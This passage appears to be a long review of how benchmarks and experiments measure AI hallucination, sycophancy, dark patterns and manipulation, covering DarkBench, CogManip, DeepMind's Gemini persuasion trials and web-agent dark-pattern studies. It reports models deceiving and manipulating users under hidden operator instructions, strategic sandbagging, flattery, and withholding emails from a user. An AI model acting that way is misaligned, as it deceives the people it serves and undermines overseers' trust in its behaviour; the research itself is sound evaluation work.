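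GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the written answers by majority vote, although all three were also being tested. For tool use, a program compared the values with the correct ones, and a model settled unclear cases. Human reviewers checked about 100 to 200 decisions per task and agreed with at least 94.9 percent of them.

The passing criteria allow a model to pass without giving a correct answer. In debunking, a model that refuses to discuss the topic passes. In the misinformation task, some questions are reasonable and only the original answer was satirical. Judges are instructed to pass any other answer to these questions without checking whether it is correct, so a model can pass with an invented answer as long as it differs from the satirical one.

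### Confident users and short answers

For the debunking task, Le Jeune and colleagues phrased the same kinds of claims in different tones. An unsure user asks whether something could be true, while a very confident user claims to firmly believe it or cites a brilliant teacher. Tone had a statistically significant effect on 10 of the 17 models, and a more confident user lowered their debunking accuracy by up to 15 percent. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The test doesn't measure how models respond to insistence, because the user makes the claim once and never argues with the reply.

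The researchers also varied the instructions in the misinformation task. Requests to be brief significantly affected 11 models and lowered their scores by up to 20 percent. Dora's explanation is that a model needs space to point out a false premise and say why it is false, while a made-up answer can be very short. The judges might instead have preferred longer answers, so the researchers reviewed 50 judgments with the brevity instruction and 50 without. They found three errors in each group, which makes a large bias unlikely, although 50 is too few to exclude a small one.

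A confident tone and an instruction to be brief can affect different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B showed no significant effect of a confident tone but did worse when told to be brief. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the opposite pattern. Many businesses ask for short answers to save money, so a test without that instruction may overstate how well the system they run avoids hallucination.

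None of the 17 models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, December 2025) reported that reasoning models were better at debunking false claims that the user stated openly, but had no statistical advantage when the falsehood was hidden in the premise of a question. Reasoning also helped little with tool use. Berenstein found no significant improvement in factuality between the newest flagship models and their predecessors from 18 months earlier, and concluded that progress had stalled.

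The article gives no hallucination scores to support that conclusion, and results from other tests are evidence against it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Parametric, and the top scores on AA-Omniscience have risen a great deal since. The difference may be because Phare's factual questions were not selected for difficulty, which would leave strong models less room to improve. Berenstein also reports that models do better in English than in French or Spanish, but attributes the gap to the models in one place and says in another that the different source materials make the cause hard to tell.

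### Answers that must match a document

FACTS Grounding, another part of the suite by Cheng and colleagues, tests faithfulness to real documents of up to about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) from fields such as finance, medicine and law. The user asks for a summary, a rewrite or an answer to a question, and the system prompt forbids outside knowledge. Two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, separately assess whether every claim that needs support has it. A response with even one unsupported claim is marked wrong, and the final score averages the two judges' results. The judges agreed with human raters on only 72 and 76 percent of 320 responses.

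A model could pass such a test by saying almost nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model responds that the company faced challenges. The document supports this response, but the response doesn't answer the question. The judges therefore also check whether a response meets the request, and count evasive responses as wrong.

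Scores on documents differ sharply from scores on recall. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9 on documents and 30.7 on recall (FACTS Parametric), while o3 scored 36.2 and 57.1. Despite its large improvement on recall, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on documents (69.0 against 74.2).

### Long answers and conversations

Most of these tests grade one response to one request. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) instead uses three-turn conversations, in which a second model plays the user and writes the follow-up questions. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. A judge takes up to five claims from each response, fetches the full text of the sources when it can, and checks that each source exists and supports the claim. The hallucination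 rate is the share of these claims that fail either check. For programming, the judge grades the whole response and looks for invented packages or functions.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0 percent without web search. A true claim counts as a failure if its citation is wrong, and the average combines individual claims in three fields with whole responses in the fourth. The rate is therefore not the share of the model's writing that was false.

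Errors became more common in later turns in the fields that required citations and less common in programming, so a single-turn test would miss both trends. Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. The decline in programming errors is probably because users move from a broad request to a narrow fix.

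### With and without web search

Without web search, a factual test measures what the model remembers and whether it abstains when it should, while with search it measures how well the model finds and reads sources. GPT-5 got 50.9 percent of SimpleQA Verified right without tools, and Haas and colleagues report that scores become nearly perfect when models can use them. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1 percent on the original SimpleQA for the reasoning version of GPT-5 with search. Comparing that score with a competitor's 50 percent without search would mostly show the effect of search.

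Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 on FACTS Parametric and 73.2 on FACTS Search, but the gap doesn't measure the benefit of search either, because the two tests have different questions. HalluHard allows a fairer comparison, since Fan and colleagues ran two models on the same material both ways. The table gives their hallucination rates in percent:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
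| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

GPT-5.2 had the lower average hallucination rate without search, but Claude Opus 4.5 had the lower rate with it. Search did not help in every subject, as GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

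On research questions, search cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1 to 6.4 percent, but the sources still did not support 51.6 percent of the model's claims. These errors are harder to catch than an invented paper because a reader who looks up the citation finds that it exists.

Two results obtained with search may not be comparable either. Cheng and colleagues gave every model the same search engine. Fan and colleagues used the search tools that OpenAI and Anthropic supply with their models, so their scores measure the model and its search tool together.

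### Other questions and the cost of an error

The high error rates in these tests partly reflect how researchers choose the questions. A question that five models have already failed is harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. GPT-5 missed or declined 44 percent of the questions on FACTS Parametric, but that figure is therefore not an estimate of how often it fails an ordinary user. Good results in one subject also don't transfer easily to others. In the first AA-Omniscience results, the leading models across the six broad fields came from three companies.

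Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers they had made up and others about real but obscure ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and tended to give false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that training exposes a model to traces of a real but minor painter, which are enough to prompt a guess. A test suite that measured abstention only with invented names could therefore give a perfect score to a model that regularly makes things up about real people.

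None of the six formulas accounts for the consequences of an error. FACTS Parametric includes a question about the rapper Kevin Abstract's home town and another about the boiling point of triphosgene, a toxic chemical. A wrong answer to either affects the model's score equally. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme also treats all errors alike. The harm depends on who asked, whether they check the answer and what they do with it, but in these tests only a judge reads the answer.

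## Fixed-prompt tests of spam and manipulation

Tests of manipulation and spam have no answer key. A tester can look up a painter's birthplace, but not the right reply to someone who says they are lonely. Instead, the tester describes the bad behaviour and asks a judge whether a response shows it, so the score depends on the description as well as on the model. A judge told to look for any attempt at friendship will flag far more replies than one told to look for attempts to keep a user from logging off.

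### DarkBench

In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of dark patterns from websites to chatbots. They described six patterns, wrote some prompts meant to provoke each, had language models write more in the same style, and reviewed the results to produce a final set of 660 prompts. A judge answers yes-or-no questions about the patterns for each response.

| Category | What the user asks | What the judge looks for |
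| --- | --- | --- |
| Brand bias | Which chatbot is best | Any sign that the model makes its own company or products look better |
| User retention | For friendship or comfort after a bad day | An attempt to foster a sense of friendship, which could increase use |
| Sycophancy | Whether the model agrees with a conspiracy theory or pseudoscience | Even slight untruthfulness that reinforces the user's views |
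| Anthropomorphism | How the model handles stress, or who influenced it most | A suggestion that it is a person or something else other than a chatbot |
| Harmful generation | For an essay in which a doctor praises starvation diets | Potentially harmful or dangerous content |
| Sneaking | To rephrase or summarise an opinion | A change in the original meaning |

The researchers gave each prompt once to 14 models from five companies. They could not reproduce the private system prompts that companies use in their chatbots, so the results describe the bare models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each judged all 9,240 responses. The published headline, that dark patterns appeared in 48 percent of cases, uses GPT-4o's judgments. So do the rates below, in percent, for some of the models:

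| Model | Brand bias | User retention | Sycophancy | Anthropomorphism | Harmful generation | Sneaking | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 41 | 3 | 1 | 32 | 84 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31 | 83 | 7 | 34 | 37 | 94 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 84 | 16 | 33 | 80 | 52 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 93 | 32 | 50 | 86 | 90 | 59 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 97 | 24 | 60 | 68 | 90 | 61 |
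| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 95 | 26 | 66 | 85 | 62 | 61 |
| All 14 models | 29 | 77 | 13 | 35 | 55 | 79 | 48 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average of all 14 models, but it changed the meaning of users' sentences far more often than GPT-4o did. The average would have misled a publisher choosing a model to edit opinion pieces.

### What people saw in the same responses

Three people labelled 1,680 of the responses to check the judges. The main measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Overall, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.70 to 0.75. They were at least 0.90 for harmful generation, but only 0.44 to 0.49 for brand bias and 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking.

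Raw agreement can make a poor judge look reliable when the behaviour is rare. Gemini's sycophancy labels matched the human labels 89 percent of the time, but its kappa was 0.27. Most of the matches were responses that neither Gemini nor the people flagged.

Kran and colleagues don't report how often people flagged each pattern, but their agreement figures allow an estimate. Let A be the share of responses on which the judge and the people agreed, and J the number that both flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged. Let a be the share of the people's flags that the judge also raised, which is the most natural reading of the paper's "agreement on yes". The share that people flagged is then

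h = (1 − A) / (a × (1/J − 1))

For GPT-4o on sneaking, A is 0.72, J is 0.64 and a is 0.95, which gives h = 0.28 / 0.534, or about 52 percent. The figures for the other two judges give 51 and 54 percent. This close match supports the reading of a. The table compares the judges' rates with these estimates, in percent:

| Category | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | People (estimated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
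| Brand bias | 15 | 19 | 29 | 14 |
| User retention | 49 | 73 | 77 | 67 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| Anthropomorphism | 18 | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Harmful generation | 56 | 50 | 55 | Close to the judges |
| Sneaking | 49 | 66 | 79 | 52 |
| Overall | 32 | 43 | 48 | 35 |

People therefore seem to have found dark patterns in about 35 percent of the responses, not 48. For brand bias, GPT-4o's rate as a judge is twice the human rate. The comparison between companies is more reliable than the rates, because the four Claude models had the lowest averages under all three judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini, which other companies made and which would not be expected to favour Claude.

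### Which categories are manipulation

Manipulation requires deceptive, exploitative or covert influence, and DarkBench's categories fit that description to different degrees. Brand bias fits well if a model quietly steers a customer towards its maker's products. But a model may praise models from its own family because they appeared often in its training text. Kran and colleagues write that some models are "explicitly designed to favor their developers' products", but a count of responses cannot establish that they were designed to do so.

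User retention is harder to assess. In one prompt, a user has had an awful day, has nobody to talk to and "could really use a friend right now". A warm reply might exploit that person's loneliness, or it might just be kind. The judge flags any attempt at friendship, without any information about whether the user then spends the evening with the chatbot or calls a relative. The 77 percent rate therefore includes both exploitative and kind replies.

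Sycophancy and anthropomorphism overlap with hallucination. A model that agrees that the Earth is flat states a falsehood, much like a model that fails Phare's debunking task. A model that describes its childhood also makes something up, but unlike a wrong date, an invented childhood may win the user's trust.

In a typical case of what DarkBench calls sneaking, a model softens the user's opinion while correcting the grammar of a sentence. The user can see the change by comparing the two versions. This would be manipulation if the model consistently pushed opinions in one direction and users failed to notice, but DarkBench measures neither.

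Harmful generation has the least to do with manipulating users and doesn't belong with the other categories. The user asks for an essay about starvation diets and gets it, so the model has not covertly influenced the user. At most, it has helped the user mislead someone else. Leaving this category out changes the ranking and removes most of the gap between GPT-4o, whose average falls from 55 to 50 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose average rises from 48 to 50 percent.

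*DarkBench+*, a later extension by Liu, Jing and colleagues, expands the list of patterns to ten categories. It used 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English to test nearly 40 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The average rate was 28 percent in Chinese and 29 percent in English. User retention was again high, at 72 and 75 percent, but anthropomorphism was only 4 and 2 percent. Newer models may have stopped posing as people, though the prompts and judges also changed.

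One of the new categories, "substantive evasion", covers responses that dodge a sensitive question instead of answering it or admitting a limit. A vague reply can therefore pass a test for harmful content but still count as manipulation in this category.

### Severity and longer conversations

DarkBench gives the same mark to a cheerful sign-off and a sustained attempt to isolate someone. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead rate 15 manipulation strategies, including false urgency, fake authority and emotional blackmail, from 0 to 10 each, for a total between 0 and 150. They ran 1,000 scenarios on 13 models. In each scenario, GPT-4o played a user with specified weaknesses and talked with the tested model for four turns. GPT-4o was also the judge.

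Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points on manipulation. All four also ranked in the top five on a general leaderboard the researchers consulted. The other top-five model, GPT-5.4, scored lower on manipulation, so high capability does not by itself make a model manipulative.

The tested model receives a "pressure prompt", hidden from the user, that states its main objective. A high total score may therefore reflect how readily a model pursues an operator's aims at the user's expense more than what it does unprompted. The judge also reads the model's written reasoning, so a model that writes out a devious plan can score higher than one that sends the user the same message without writing one.

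Across 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model flatly denying facts or doubling down on a falsehood. It gave the highest average ratings to flattering feedback, tactical deception and strategic sandbagging (holding back or feigning weakness). Yue and colleagues compared the ratings with the simulated user's resistance, meaning how well it kept its independent judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra point for fake authority was associated with a drop of 0.126 in resistance, compared with 0.0045 for obfuscation. Higher ratings for sandbagging were associated with slightly more resistance. The total score still weights all strategies equally.

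GPT-4o is also a poor substitute for a person who is actually lonely or in debt. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes how likely a model is to manipulate (propensity) from how well the manipulation works (efficacy), and measures efficacy in experiments with people.

MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 48,540 simulated conversations that test ten models, including newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 809 checks for good or bad behaviour. Each check has six scenarios, half with a teenage user and half with an adult. In emotional conversations, the models avoided soliciting further engagement in 1.7 percent of cases and avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3 percent.

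The conversations also contained failures that would not appear in a single-prompt test. One model gave a user a balanced way to think about a job offer, but told them to turn it down when they pressed for a definite answer. In another conversation, the model first asked for a student's own ideas but eventually wrote the whole essay.

An outside panel's majority verdict matched the judge's in 83.3 percent of cases. The experts agreed much less with each other on some checks, with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, ranging from 0.121 to 0.538. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from the concepts themselves and would remain even with a better judge model. MIT Media Lab also cautions that the scores come from stress tests and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

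### One task does not predict another

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether manipulation is a stable trait, so that a model that manipulates a lot in one setting also does so in others. They tested six models in six settings and 13,590 scenarios, varying the instructions, the reward for success and how useful manipulation would be. They used fixed rules rather than a judge model to produce the main scores.

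The sales setting shows that a test of manipulation can check answers against known facts. The model plays a seller and receives a product's true features and known defects. A scripted buyer asks five factual questions, and a program compares each response with the record and classes it as accurate, misleading or false. In another setting, the model sorts 20 emails for a product manager under a hidden instruction that penalises it for passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. The score is the difference between how often the model withholds those messages and how often it withholds others.

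The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five settings, using the scenarios whose instructions allowed manipulation. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The average correlation was 0.055. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in sales, and those two rankings had a correlation of −0.54.

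With only six models, each correlation is very uncertain. The settings also measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement between rankings. The debate score depends on whether other models change their positions, while the score in the shared-fund game is the proportion of tokens a player keeps back, which requires no deception. Even so, a good score on one of these tasks would be little help in choosing a model for another, and the same problem affects any suite that calls its results "manipulation".

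The factors that increased manipulation also varied by setting. In sales, the main factor was whether the product was defective, because honest answers about a defect would ruin the sale. In the shared-fund game, it was the wording of the instructions, and in a bargaining game, the penalty for lying. A test suite with only sound products could therefore make a dishonest seller look honest. In the email setting, the Claude model hid almost nothing even when the instructions permitted manipulation, while four of the other five models scored above 0.25.

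### Honesty, accuracy and recognition

The seller in this test is given the true facts, so a false answer is probably not due to ignorance. Honesty tests try to distinguish dishonesty from ignorance for facts that a model learned in training. Yue and colleagues describe MASK as a test of whether models under pressure make false statements that conflict with their own beliefs. "Belief" needs a practical definition, such as the answer that the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another.

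An honesty test compares a statement with the model's belief instead of the facts or a document, so it can give the opposite result to a hallucination test. Suppose a kettle has a one-year guarantee, but a model consistently answers two years when a neutral user asks. If it also tells a customer two years, it has hallucinated without being dishonest. If the shop instructs it to play down guarantees and it tells the customer one year, the statement is true but dishonest, because it contradicts the model's belief.

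A model that believes the right answer but states a wrong one fails both tests. More knowledge can reduce hallucination, but it does not by itself make a model more honest, since a model with full knowledge of a product's defects is better able to conceal them.

Recognising manipulation is also a separate ability. In *DarkPatterns-LLM*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2025) showed six models harmful responses and asked whether each was safe and what kind of harm it involved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on their main measure, the "Manipulation Resistance Index", with 89.7. But the models only classified text they were given, so a model could score perfectly and still use guilt-tripping in its own responses.

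The procedure presents the harmful response from each of the set's 401 examples. A model that always answered "unsafe" would get the safety question right every time, even if it would also label every harmless message unsafe. The models did worst on harm to autonomy, averaging 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with 84.3 percent for physical harm.

### Refusing to help with spam and scams

Spam has no category of its own in DarkBench, DarkBench+ or CogManip. Suites that cover it usually test whether the model refuses, as DarkBench does for harmful generation. The tester asks for a scam message, an impersonation or disinformation, and the judge checks whether the model supplied it. This is comparatively easy to judge, which helps explain why people and judge models agreed so well on harmful generation. Their agreement shows that they can recognise a harmful-looking response, but not that a refusal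 would have prevented any harm.

Another problem with refusal tests is that the same email can be marketing or spam. A request for a friendly notice telling customers to log in and renew their membership could come from a gym or from a fraudster who will add a link to a fake login page.

Testers can get around this by stating the criminal purpose in the prompt. The test then measures how a model responds to people who say they are committing fraud, which a fraudster can leave out. A model might score 100 by refusing all 20 requests that contain the word "scam", but write the same 20 emails when the word is missing.

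A stricter model that refuses to write any renewal notice also scores 100, but it is no help to the gym. Scale AI's FORTRESS exposes models that refuse everything by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones. Pairing doesn't work when the two requests are identical, because no response is right for both users.

A single prompt also doesn't show scale. One misleading product review may be a joke, but 10,000 from one account are probably a campaign. The company that runs the model could notice the volume, and an assistant with a mailing tool would have the recipient list, but a fixed prompt usually includes neither. A high refusal score is therefore evidence that a model declines openly harmful requests, but weak evidence about how much spam people could produce with it.

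Liu and colleagues instead exclude responses in which a model refused for safety reasons, which can penalise caution. Suppose one model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and gives harmful responses to 10 of the other 20, while a second refuses none of the 100 and gives 40 harmful responses. Excluding refusals gives the first model a harmful rate of 50 percent and the second 40 percent, so the first looks worse even though it gave only a quarter as many harmful responses.

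### When websites manipulate the model

Dark patterns made for human shoppers can also manipulate web agents, which are models that click through websites on a user's behalf. A shop may add insurance to the basket by default or hide the button that declines a subscription. Unlike prompt injection, this kind of manipulation doesn't require the page to contain instructions for an AI.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) includes 600 purpose-built tasks with dark patterns and another 100 from real websites. On the 600, the dark patterns succeeded against agents 60 to 79 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. When the researchers removed the patterns from these sites, the agents completed nearly every task and never ended up with the unwanted result, so the patterns caused the failures.

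Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found a very different result in *SusBench*. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites and gave agents 313 tasks. The agents avoided the patterns 62 to 68 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for 29 human participants. People failed about equally often in both studies, but agents did much worse than people only in the first.

Agents in both studies ran on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, although the software around the models differed. The results differ most for fake social proof, such as invented claims about how many people are buying a product. It worked on agents in 60 to 94 percent of Cuvin and colleagues' generated tasks, whereas the agents Guo and colleagues tested avoided it about 93 percent of the time.

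Artificial websites cannot be the whole explanation, because Cuvin and colleagues' agents also fell for 55 to 71 percent of the patterns taken from real websites. Task design may explain part of the difference. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a claim of popularity appears above a free-trial offer with a plain "No, thanks" button. An agent told to buy something else can easily decline the offer. A false claim about which product is most popular is harder to ignore when the task is to choose a product.

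## Experiments that measure the effect on people

In DarkBench and similar tests, judges score transcripts, which do not show whether anyone believed the model, changed a decision or lost money. A model could try to make users feel guilty in every reply without having any effect, or change many minds with a few plausible sentences that no judge would flag.

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people by chance either to talk to the model or to do something else. With enough people, the groups are alike on average, so a difference in what they later believe or do is probably due to the conversation. Only asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation is not enough, because ten minutes of thinking about a subject can change someone's mind without any manipulation.

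### DeepMind's nine experiments

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, released in March 2026, applies this method to Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). They measured how often the model tried to manipulate people (propensity) separately from how well the manipulation worked (efficacy).

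Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. One UK policy question was whether the government should end tax breaks for private schools. In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two food supplements. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

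- The control group turned over cards that favoured one side and did not talk to the model.
- The "goal only" group talked to Gemini, which had hidden instructions to win them over to one side, but without inventing misinformation or deceiving them.
- The "goal and cues" group talked to Gemini when its instructions also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, which the researchers call cues.

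After at least five exchanges, participants gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the model's side moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted a belief as flipped if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint.

Each participant also had two chances to act. The first, signing a petition or asking to consult a financial or health adviser, cost nothing. In the second, they could donate part of their bonus, usually a few pounds or dollars, to a campaign group, stake it on their investment plan or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

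### Effects by subject

The table gives the percentage of participants who showed each outcome, calculated from the study's raw counts. The odds ratios compare each Gemini group with the cards group. Odds are the number of people who showed the outcome divided by the number who did not, and a ratio of 1 means the odds were the same in both groups.

| Outcome | Subject | Cards | Goal only | Goal and cues | Odds ratio, goal only | Odds ratio, goal and cues |
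| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief strengthened | Policy | 47 | 55 | 56 | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| | Finance | 17 | 42 | 49 | 3.53 | 4.76 |
| | Health | 58 | 50 | 59 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Belief flipped | Policy | 31 | 46 | 49 | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| | Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| | Health | 46 | 41 | 55 | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| Petition or adviser | Policy | 34 | 39 | 40 | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| | Finance | 17 | 19 | 20 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
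| | Health | 20 | 21 | 21 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Money | Policy | 12 | 15 | 15 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| | Finance | 52 | 60 | 62 | 1.38 | 1.52 |
| | Health | 10 | 10 | 11 | 1.02 | 1.16 |

Gemini had its largest effects in finance. In policy, it changed beliefs and produced more petition signatures than the cards, but the increase in donations was not statistically significant. In health, it had no significant effect on behaviour. When not instructed to use cues, it strengthened fewer health beliefs than the cards did.

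Some of the gap between topics comes from the cards, which strengthened 58 percent of beliefs in health but only 17 percent in finance. The model therefore had a much lower baseline to beat in finance. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from people who had tried the supplements, which may be more convincing than the analysts' views on the finance cards. Participants also found Gemini less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, possibly because of its safeguards on medical topics.

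The finance result for staked money is also hard to interpret as manipulation, because it counts people who staked their bonus on their own final plan, whichever fund the plan favoured. A conversation that helped people understand the funds could have raised this figure by making them more confident.

### Whether cues predict success

To measure propensity, a language model judge looked for eight cues in Gemini's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, turning people against an out-group, casting doubt on other sources of information, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies when the instructions called for these cues and in 8.8 percent when they did not.

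These rates depend heavily on the judge. It was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but only 57 percent on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Experts who reviewed a small sample agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance would predict, and they agreed with laypeople no more than chance would predict. But the same judge labelled both groups, so the large difference between the groups is more trustworthy than either rate.

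The judge counted cues only in the policy experiments, so only there can we compare propensity directly with efficacy. Gemini used cues in about three and a half times as many replies when told to, yet people responded almost the same way. With the instruction, 49 percent of opposing beliefs flipped, compared with 46 percent without it, and 40 percent of participants signed the petition, compared with 39 percent. The difference in flipped beliefs has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the cues may have had a modest effect that the study could not detect.

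In finance and health, the instruction to use cues significantly increased three of the eight outcomes, including flipped beliefs in health. Without cue counts for those conversations, it is unclear whether the cues themselves caused the increases.

The researchers also tested whether conversations containing a particular cue had different outcomes. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while turning people against an out-group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more change in belief. The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons. Appeals to fear may put people off, or Gemini may have used them with people who were already resisting.

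If a test suite defined its manipulation score as the share of replies without a cue, Gemini would score about 70 with the manipulative instructions and 91 without them. A buyer would see a large improvement, although the two versions changed the minds of nearly the same number of people about policy.

Counting cues is still useful. The DeepMind researchers consider an attempt at manipulation harmful in itself because it bypasses a person's reasoning, and a developer can count attempts before releasing a model. But a cue count can't show how many people a model would sway. The outcome also matters under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which, as the researchers describe it, prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

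### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. For example, Indian participants were more likely to sign, donate or seek advice on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

These comparisons combine all three groups, including the people who only saw cards, so they show how readily participants in each country changed their minds or acted, not how much the model contributed. The policy questions also differed. Indian participants discussed farm subsidies and gig work, while American participants discussed Medicaid and public broadcasting. The results are a good reason to repeat such tests in each country, but they do not establish that Gemini is more manipulative in one country than another.

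### Persuasion, manipulation and the laboratory

Manipulation is only one form of persuasion. These experiments count someone persuaded by a good argument as a success for the model, even though that person was not manipulated. The researchers acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy". Isolating the effect of manipulation would require another group in which the model argued openly and used no cues. The goal-only group comes close, but the model's aim was hidden and 8.8 percent of its replies on policy still contained a cue.

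As in CogManip, the model was following hidden instructions, so the results don't show what it does by default. The DeepMind researchers have some evidence of its default behavior from simulated conversations in which another model played the participant. Cues appeared in 64.5 percent of replies when the model had the manipulative instructions, 22.3 percent when it had only a goal, and 1.9 percent when its task was to help the user decide.

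The first two rates are more than double those with real people. Simulated users behave differently, and the researchers could give the model more aggressive instructions when no person would read the replies, so a rate from simulated conversations is a poor estimate of what people would encounter.

The participants came from crowd-working platforms, talked to the model once and risked very little. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of the work, cautions that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. A companion chatbot may talk to someone every day for months, and an investor may risk their savings. The DeepMind researchers and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both point out that experiments cannot ethically reproduce serious losses.

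*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong et al., 2026) studied a chatbot that had not been told to persuade people. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbot much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 with the chatbot, £28.30 with a person and £30.40 without advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few pounds.

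When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, close to what human advisers suggested. Testing the model only with a fixed prompt would have given a very misleading picture of its advice. Participants also rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, so asking users whether a chatbot manipulated them may fail to detect flattery.

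### Persuasiveness and accuracy

The largest of these experiments on political persuasion links manipulation to hallucination. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about political issues. They told the models to argue for a given position and compared the participants' later opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. An automated system, checked against professional fact-checkers, rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

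The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and moral appeals worked less well, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Across the instructions, models shifted opinions more when they made more checkable claims.

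Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy did not rise with the number of claims. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62 percent when it was instructed to use facts and 78 percent with other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive setups, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 percent, or roughly seven, were inaccurate. Across all setups, they averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 percent, or roughly one, were inaccurate.

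The inaccuracy may be a side effect of producing so many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate without making it less persuasive.

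A suite could easily miss this failure, and a model could score well on both hallucination and manipulation while still misleading voters. The hallucination test might use neutral factual questions, which don't lead the model to pile up evidence for one side. The manipulation test might count cues such as DeepMind's eight, none of which covers an invented statistic in an otherwise calm argument.

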